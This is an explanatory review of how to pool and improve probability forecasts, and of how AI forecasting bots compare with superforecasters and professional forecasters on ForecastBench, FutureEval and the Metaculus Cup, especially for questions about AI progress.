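The project did not randomise its third method, which was to put the best forecasters, called superforecasters, in teams together. No equally skilled forecasters stayed in regular teams for comparison, so the superforecasters' lead reflects both their existing skill and whatever they gained from each other. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams.

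Elite forecasters' accuracy was partly due to skill. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu) also describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, and reports that intelligence predicts it before a person has any track record.

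#### Better calibration

Training improved calibration as well as accuracy, mainly by reducing overconfidence. The remaining overconfidence was worst among people who claimed certainty early. When they gave an outcome a 100% chance in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Year-ahead forecasters have even more reason to be wary of certainty, because there is more time for something unexpected to happen.

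### How to pool five forecasts

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 55%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 72% and the median, the middle forecast, is 70%. If the lowest forecaster had said 5% instead, the mean would fall to 62% and the median would stay the same. Using the median therefore limits the effect of one wildly wrong forecast, but also of one well-informed forecast that is far from the rest.

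A third method averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, which gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. A fourth gives more weight to people with good track records. The last step in many systems is to push the pooled probability away from 50%, often called "extremizing". Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

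$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

which multiplies the log-odds by $a$. With $a=1$, nothing changes, and larger values push harder.

| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 70% |
| Mean | 72% |
| Average of the log-odds | 74% |
| Mean, with four times the weight on the person who said 55% | 66% |
| Mean, with four times the weight on the person who said 90% | 79% |
| Mean, pushed with $a=1.5$ | 80% |

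Pooling forecasts generally improves accuracy. On the 2022 tournament's questions, some of which were about AI, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. The choice of pooling method can change the combined forecast by up to 14 points, and choosing among the more elaborate methods requires evidence about the forecasters.

#### When pushing helps

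According to Baron and colleagues, average probability forecasts are often too close to 50%, partly because of random error. If the best estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. These errors don't affect the median in the same way.

The other reason applies to the median too. People who know that they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has more information than any of its members. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A person who sees $h$ heads in $n$ flips should then give the next flip a chance of heads of

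$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If two people each see one flip, and both flips are heads, each says 2/3. Anyone who knew about both flips would say 3/4.

If five people each see a different flip land heads, each still says 67%, but their combined evidence supports 6/7, or 86%. Raising the forecast from 67% to 86% requires an $a$ of about 2.6 and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.159 to 0.122 (on the 0-to-1 scale).

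#### When pushing does harm

Suppose instead that all five people watched the same flip. They give the same five answers, but together they know no more than any one of them does, so 67% is already right. Raising the forecast to 86% worsens the expected score from 0.222 to 0.259, which is worse than the score for answering 50%. The person pooling the forecasts can't tell from them alone which case applies.

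Shared information can even make the average too extreme. If two people see the same two heads and each also sees a different tail, each has seen two heads and one tail and puts the chance of heads at 60%. Their average is also 60%, but the full evidence is two heads and two tails, which gives 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that shared information weakens the case for moving the average further from 50% and sometimes reverses it.

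They also object to pushing forecasts away from 50% when everybody knows a different base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast there is a bold claim that rain is unusually likely. The formula with $a=1.5$ would lower it to 35%, closer to the base rate. Striking technology predictions usually don't come true within a year, so a pooled forecast of 40% can be bold in the same way.

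The evidence on real questions is favourable but limited. Good Judgment's researchers chose $a$ using earlier seasons, and the best values for the fourth season were 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different information. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the amount of extremizing must also be fitted to past data. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because people's original forecasts were too extreme.

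Pushing AI forecasts far toward 0% or 100% seems unwise. Forecasters tend to read the same benchmark results and company announcements, and some of their forecasts in the Metaculus tournament on AI progress were already much too confident. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Pushing with $a=1.5$ would have cut that to 0.4% and raised the log penalty from 3.8 to 5.6. This is one example chosen after the event, but there are too few independent AI results to establish a better value of $a$.

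### Polls against prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. If the contract costs 30 cents, the price implies about a 30% chance of the event. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so in theory the price should reflect what all the traders know.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compared prediction markets with polls by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to one or the other to forecast 261 geopolitical events. The market was more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to accurate forecasters and recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest at the start of long-running questions, which most closely resembles year-ahead forecasting. Part of that lead may have come from teamwork,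 since the traders did not work in teams.

A later paper, *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), compared elite and ordinary forecasters in both systems on 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season. It found that the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system. The scores are again on the 0-to-2 scale.

| | Team polls | Prediction markets |
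|---|---|---|
| Elite forecasters | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Other forecasters | 0.203 | 0.215 |

Elite crowds had scores about 21% lower (lower is better) than ordinary crowds, even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large. A simple average of the elite polls beat the most elaborate pooling of the ordinary polls by 15%. Although the elaborate method gave the most accurate person in ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median person, good weighting could not make up for weaker forecasters. The difference between polls and markets could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

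The elite traders worked alone and still did well, which suggests that the superforecasters' advantage doesn't depend entirely on their teams. But these forecasters were not all randomly assigned to polls or markets, and some chose which to join.

The elite crowds had an advantage because they were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. In the polls, they scored 0.44 on this measure, against 0.37 for the other crowds. Calibration error was nearly the same, at 0.009 for the elite crowds and 0.008 for the others. Recalibrating a weaker crowd's forecasts can make its probabilities better match how often events happen, but it won't give the crowd the knowledge to tell which events will happen.

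These experiments don't show whose AI forecasts deserve more weight. Superforecasters earned that title by forecasting geopolitical questions, and in the 2022 tournament they did worse than domain experts on all four resolved AI questions. A panel that weights its members by track record should probably use their record on AI, but it will need many resolved questions first.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that forecasts combining market prices with traders' stated probabilities were more accurate than prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that the prices did not reflect.

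*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), published by the market's own operator, reports an average calibration error below one percentage point across 1,141 markets over twelve years. But good calibration across all topics doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI. Forecasters in the 2021 contest hosted by Hypermind badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH benchmark.

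### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people recruited online for numerical forecasts on six questions that would resolve about five weeks later. The topics included share prices, migration, flights and the number of AI papers that would appear in December.

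The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model, told to ignore base rates and be overconfident. The third, given to the control group, was an older, weaker model told not to forecast. No group worked without a chatbot, so the trial can't measure how much better people forecast with an assistant than alone.

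Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the deliberately poor one. The poor assistant's forecasts were further off than the good assistant's on all six questions, and its estimate of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true number. One explanation is that discussing numbers with any capable model makes people think harder.

A question about Bitcoin's computing power complicates this. Many people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price and answered far too low, while the poor assistant led people to much higher numbers that happened to be closer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. This result is more plausible, but the researchers dropped the question after seeing the data.

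Only one question, about the number of AI papers, concerned AI. On that question, users of the good assistant had 56% less error than the control group, and users of the poor assistant had 31% less. Predicting the number of papers a few weeks ahead is very different from predicting what models will be able to do in a year.

The trial also did not test calibration, because participants gave single numbers instead of probabilities or ranges. They could have become both more accurate and more overconfident.

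An assistant can also lead a whole crowd to make the same mistake, which pooling the forecasts won't remove. Without the Bitcoin question, the pooled median's average error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the poor assistant. The poor assistant made the crowd less accurate, even though it helped individuals on average. But across all six questions, the crowd with the poor assistant did best, so this finding needs another trial.

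More recent sources add little experimental evidence. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites a finding that people forecast better with an AI than alone, but it studies how people build forecasting bots. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, argues for combining superforecasters with AI in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), but it doesn't report a trial.

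GPT-4 Turbo is also three years old, and it had no internet access in the trial. A current model would probably give much better advice, but a person using it might not improve on the model's own forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to chess, where people could improve on a computer's play for about ten years, until computers played better without them. Bots can now forecast by themselves, so a new trial should include people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

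### Questions that resolve late or never

Training, weighting and recalibration all depend on feedback, which arrives too late for questions about AI in 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that accurate forecasters can get more weight on distant questions, though it acknowledges that extending such weights to long horizons is an open problem. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If the same is true for AI milestones, weighting forecasters by short-term accuracy would hardly change the pooled long-term forecast.

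#### Predicting a second panel

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by rewarding people for predicting the median answer of a second panel, which works separately under the same rule. If the panels can't communicate, each person's best guess of the other panel's median may be the answer the evidence best supports. The organisers can then pay people within days, even if the question is never settled.

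Reciprocal scoring can reward a mistake that both panels share. Suppose someone in 2022 had privately given AI a 50% chance of Olympiad gold but expected a second panel of superforecasters to say about 2%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded that person for answering 2%. Most forecasters have tended to be wrong about AI in the same direction, so this could discourage the people with the most useful views from reporting them.

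A fair test would use questions that resolve within a year, and would pay some people for predicting the other panel's answers and others for accuracy. If both groups scored equally well on AI questions, that would be more reason to trust the first method on distant ones. Organisers would still need to explain what the answers mean, since people have already mistaken predicted votes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for probabilities.

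#### Splitting a question

Decomposition means splitting a question into easier parts. Take the LEAP question on whether the Clay Institute will recognise an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. Because of the two-year waiting period, a proof has to appear by the end of 2028, and the institute then has to accept it in time. A forecaster who gives the first step 50%, and the second 60% if the first happens, gets

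$$0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$$

This separates doubts about AI from doubts about the institute's rules. But multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. If both estimates are ten percentage points too low, the answer is 20% instead of 30%. More steps make this worse, and a forecaster can also overlook a route to the outcome that skips one of them.

Good Judgment's scenario training included decision trees, but the experiments tested whole courses, so they don't show whether splitting questions into parts helped. The best AI example is the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast, which would have been much closer if respondents had extrapolated each company's growth separately. That calculation was made after the result was known, so splitting questions still needs to be tested in an experiment.

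#### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. It can connect a distant outcome to a signpost that resolves soon. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI passes some demanding test by the end of 2027. If it does, the forecaster sees a 50% chance of a larger milestone by 2035, and otherwise 10%. The overall forecast for 2035 should then be

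$$0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.22$$

At the end of 2027, the forecast should move to about 50% or 10%, unless other news also affects it. If it stays at 22%, the forecaster either never believed the conditional forecasts or failed to update. This check can expose inconsistency eight years before the main question resolves, but it can't show whether 50% was the right number.

The Good Judgment tournament included some conditional questions, but Mellers and colleagues combined the scores for these with the scores for ordinary questions. Scoring conditional questions separately is difficult because organisers normally cancel the branch whose condition doesn't occur, so they never learn whether the forecast for that branch was any good.

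## AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting bots are much cheaper and faster than panels of people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a bot whether people would catch half as many colds by 2040. The bot answered in five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. Hiring a team of superforecasters for a question like that would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. If bots are as accurate as the best human forecasters, and if their skill extends to questions about AI, anyone who wants a year-ahead forecast about AI could get a good one today.

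### How a forecasting bot works

One question in a recent tournament for bots was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. A bot might first split this into sub-questions, such as whether the company has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after hiring them. It would then search for news on each, make several forecasts, combine them and perhaps adjust the result.

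*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes a system from Cassi, a forecasting company. The system writes sub-questions and search queries, fetches articles, and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several AI models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability. If the question comes from a prediction market and this probability is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

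xAI did much less. It gave a preview of its Grok 4.20 model the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. The two systems were tied in early 2026, so an elaborate design is not essential if the model is good enough.

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots to compare models. All the bots use the same prompt, which is about 30 lines long. Each bot searches the internet, answers the prompt five times and combines the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario leading to each possible answer. It also tells the model to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

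### Which design choices go with success

Metaculus surveys the people who enter bots in its tournaments and compares their answers with the bots' scores. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' research, covers the autumn 2025 survey, which 39 bot makers answered. The survey's strongest finding among prize winners was that bots that capped their probabilities, for example by keeping them between 5% and 95%, scored better.

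Capping might help because Metaculus uses a log score, multiplied by 100, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Changing a forecast from 99% to 95% lowers the score by about 4 points if the event happens and raises it by about 161 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves a bot's average score on its 99% forecasts if more than about 2.5% of them are wrong. Bots make such mistakes when they misread a rule, rely on old news or assume that an open question has already resolved.

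But Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, which analyses the spring 2026 survey, found no link between capping and success. In the table's correlations with tournament scores, 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is no relationship.

| Choice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping extreme probabilities | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
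| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Hours spent building the bot | +0.08 | +0.32 |

Newer models may be less overconfident, which would make caps less useful. Cassi says it doesn't recalibrate its forecasts because it finds current models broadly well calibrated. The two surveys also compared different groups, since the first two autumn figures leave out bots that won nothing. Or the autumn result may have been luck, because a survey that tests dozens of choices on about 40 bots will turn up some strong correlations by chance.

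Of the 33 features tested in the spring survey, four had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42). Bots that pushed their forecasts further from 50% tended to do worse (−0.30), which fits the doubts about extremizing when forecasters share the same information, but this could also be chance.

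Metaculus' own bots give better evidence about models, because they share a prompt. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The bot that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the pairs were independent. Changing the search service made no consistent difference.

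Good software around the model, or scaffolding, also seems to matter more than it used to. The best simple bot came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. In the autumn tournament, the top five bots with scaffolding beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates this is worth about nine months of model progress.

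Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against a team of professional forecasters, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they had to include weaker bots.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from regularly updated data on conflicts, economies and share prices, and from facts in Wikipedia. The other half are "market" questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND. Market questions often concern one-off events, so the institute considers them the better test of judgement.

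Systems join at different times and answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions in its main ranking, it subtracts the market's own squared error. If $p_i$ is the system's forecast, $m_i$ the market price on the day forecasts are due and $o_i$ the outcome, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i-o_i)^2-(m_i-o_i)^2\right]$$

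A negative score means the system beat the market. If the market gave an event 70%, the system gave it 80%, and the event happened, the score for that question is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05.

A new system enters the main ranking 50 days after its first forecast, so that enough questions have resolved to make its position fairly stable. A preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions, takes about ten days.

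In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for a difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Although 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking, the institute considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

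AI matched top human forecasters sooner than most forecasts suggested. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a 2025 disagreement about when this would happen. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. In January 2026 the institute's trend line pointed to November 2026, about four months later than it actually happened.

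The institute plans a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. No results from it appear to have come out by early December.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, FutureEval, in which bots and people answer the same questions during the same few days. The people are ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their record on its site. They have three days for each question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots can't see. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median.

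If the event happens, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}$$

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of No. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. These averages come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

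| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value Wilson reports. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means they gave about 0.3% less.

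The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better. If the teams were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. In the spring, scores varied between questions by about 18 points in either direction, so reliably detecting even that season's gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,700 questions, and the tournament had 99. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The improvement since mid-2025 is much larger than chance can explain, although the bots, the Pros and the questions may all have changed between seasons.

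A near-zero average can also hide differences. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on questions about quantities and worse on the other types, though the samples were small.

Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, so the best bots' results are a poor guide to how a randomly chosen bot would perform.

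### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In the final standings for spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. One of Metaculus' simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130.

Bots did even better in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives interim standings for 20 August, when bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first, followed by two people, then the bots cassi and manticAI. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final standings yet.

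These rankings are weaker evidence than the team comparison. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and so many contestants that some would finish near the top by luck.

### The human baseline dates from 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing systems that keep improving with an old human score. No recent system has answered the same questions as those superforecasters, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Superforecasters might also do better now than they did in 2024, because they can use current AI assistants.

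Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether the market was unusually easy or hard to beat on the 2024 questions, and found that correcting for this would barely change the result. FutureEval's 2026 results are a better reply to the objection, because people and bots answered the same questions and the best teams also scored about the same.

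### Copying market prices

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their predictions are due, so a system could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus worked out how much the prices are worth, using a ForecastBench index on which higher is better and always answering 50% gets 50.

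| Forecaster, market questions | Index in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models would have done better by copying the market price exactly. Three-quarters of the 273 entries in the ranking scored no higher than they would have by copying it. Most entries therefore haven't shown they can improve on a market, and a respectable score on market questions can come mostly from the market price.

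Copying market prices can't explain the top scores, however. Cassi's system checks its own forecast against the price and sometimes adjusts it, but it still did better than the price alone. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right, so the comparison with Cassi is fair in that respect. But it measures how much each can improve on a market price, and someone asking a new question about AI will often have no market to start from.

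Some market questions also need little judgement. Good Judgment's examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a bot can largely answer from climate data.

### Many entries, many chances

By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters on enough resolved market questions to compare them with the market. Dominus finds that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of so many forecasters will look excellent by luck. Dominus says the forecasters lost to the price they were shown, but the calculation appears to use a later, more accurate price from the day forecasts were due, so the test is somewhat too harsh.

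When each is tested alone, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were always the human comparison. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute chose because it topped the ranking. Most of the questions behind that ranking were probably also in Dominus's test, so some of the luck that put the system on top would count again.

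FutureEval avoids this problem by picking its bot team using only questions that the Pros did not answer, then comparing the teams on the questions the Pros did answer. A bot that was lucky on the first set has no advantage on the second.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Several papers have said that AI matches or beats human forecasters, based on tests with questions that had already resolved. A backtest like this is quick, but the answer may be in the model's training data, and a search limited to old articles can still return pages updated later. Telling a model to ignore answers in its training data doesn't work well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to do this had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models trained without the answers.

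The review also describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system was ahead only after recalibration, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd, and the result did not hold up on other questions. A more careful system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but 1.65% of its search results contained leaks, which could matter when the lead is only 0.003.

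Leaks of this kind can't explain the results from ForecastBench's live rounds or FutureEval, because nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts. Backtests are useful for improving a bot if the builder enforces a strict cut-off date, but they are poor evidence that it forecasts as well as the best people.

### Whether bots can forecast AI progress

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat the top human forecasters on traditional questions, but he called AI itself a "forecasting anomaly", a subject where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, citing the 5% chance they gave in mid-2026 to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some of the experts he consulted don't agree that there is a problem.

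The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were about right on several benchmarks, so "every year" is too strong a claim about people. There is little evidence on whether it is true of bots. Alexander cites the failed forecasts that Todd collected, but people made most of those. The 5% forecast combined human and AI judgements, so it doesn't show how the bots would have done alone.

The tournaments also don't show how well bots predict AI progress. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but Metaculus' spring analysis breaks down team scores by question type, not by subject. Its published examples, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public and whether the US government would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, are about companies and governments. A bot could answer them well and still predict poorly how good next year's models will be. ForecastBench's dataset questions draw on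 general statistics, so few are likely to test this.

The State of AI Report's ten predictions from October 2025 are one small set of AI questions with both scores and a horizon of about a year. The odds that Mowshowitz got from GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet scored much better than answering 50% to everything. But only two of the ten predictions came true, so giving each a 20% chance would have scored 0.16, the same as GPT-5 Pro and only slightly worse than Claude. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, so the models deserve credit for giving most of them odds below 50%. Still, GPT-5 Pro's score is no evidence that it could tell which predictions would come true, and Claude's is only weak evidence.

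Those predictions also test something other than what Alexander complained about. They were mostly about what companies, investors and politicians would do, and the report had selected striking events. A sceptical forecaster does well on such a list, but would have done badly in 2026 on questions about benchmark scores or open mathematical problems.

Bots may be too cautious when they forecast AI progress. Metaculus' standard prompt instructs them to favour the status quo, which is good advice for most questions but risky in a field where a benchmark score can double in a year. A model's knowledge also ends before its release, so it may underestimate what the newest systems can do unless it finds newer information by searching. Bots that rely on human forecasts will also repeat their errors. But a bot can check dozens of trend lines in minutes, which would have improved many of the human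 forecasts. Finding out which effect is larger would require scoring bots on a large set of questions about AI capabilities.

### Conditional and causal questions

People who make decisions about AI often want to know what would happen if a company or government did something. Forecasting companies including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell answers to such conditional questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought that current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and would improve gradually. They are working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

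Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Alexander uses the example of whether a Democratic election victory would harm the economy. When Democrats are in opposition, a bad economy can help them win and then continue after the election, so a recession may be more likely after they win even if their policies do no harm.

Some made-up numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is weak before the election. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning and there is a 40% chance of a recession afterwards. If it is strong, those chances are 30% and 10%. The winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a recession if the opposition wins is then

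$$\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.4+0.5\times0.3\times0.1}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx 32\%$$

If the opposition loses, the same calculation gives 17%. Someone who took the difference for an effect of the election would be wrong.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by comparing cases where the economy started out the same. Doing this for ten yes-or-no background factors produces 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a bot. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

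Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see how much that decision changes the outcome. They can then compare a bot's accuracy on ordinary, conditional and causal questions. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting AI policy, but the differences in accuracy between the three kinds of question might be similar in both.

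### How short the tests are

Most of the evidence for bots' accuracy comes from questions that resolve within weeks or a few months. FutureEval's spring tournament opened on 7 January 2026 and its questions resolved by the end of May, so none lasted five months. A system's first place in ForecastBench's main ranking depends on questions that resolved within 50 days.

On questions that resolve within a few weeks, a bot gains a lot from finding the latest news quickly and knowing how often things stay the same. Both help less on questions about the next year, because several new AI models may come out in that time and companies can change their plans. A bot that matches the Pros on questions about the next month might therefore be better or worse than them at forecasting a year ahead.

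ForecastBench includes some questions with longer horizons, but they take a long time to resolve. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026.
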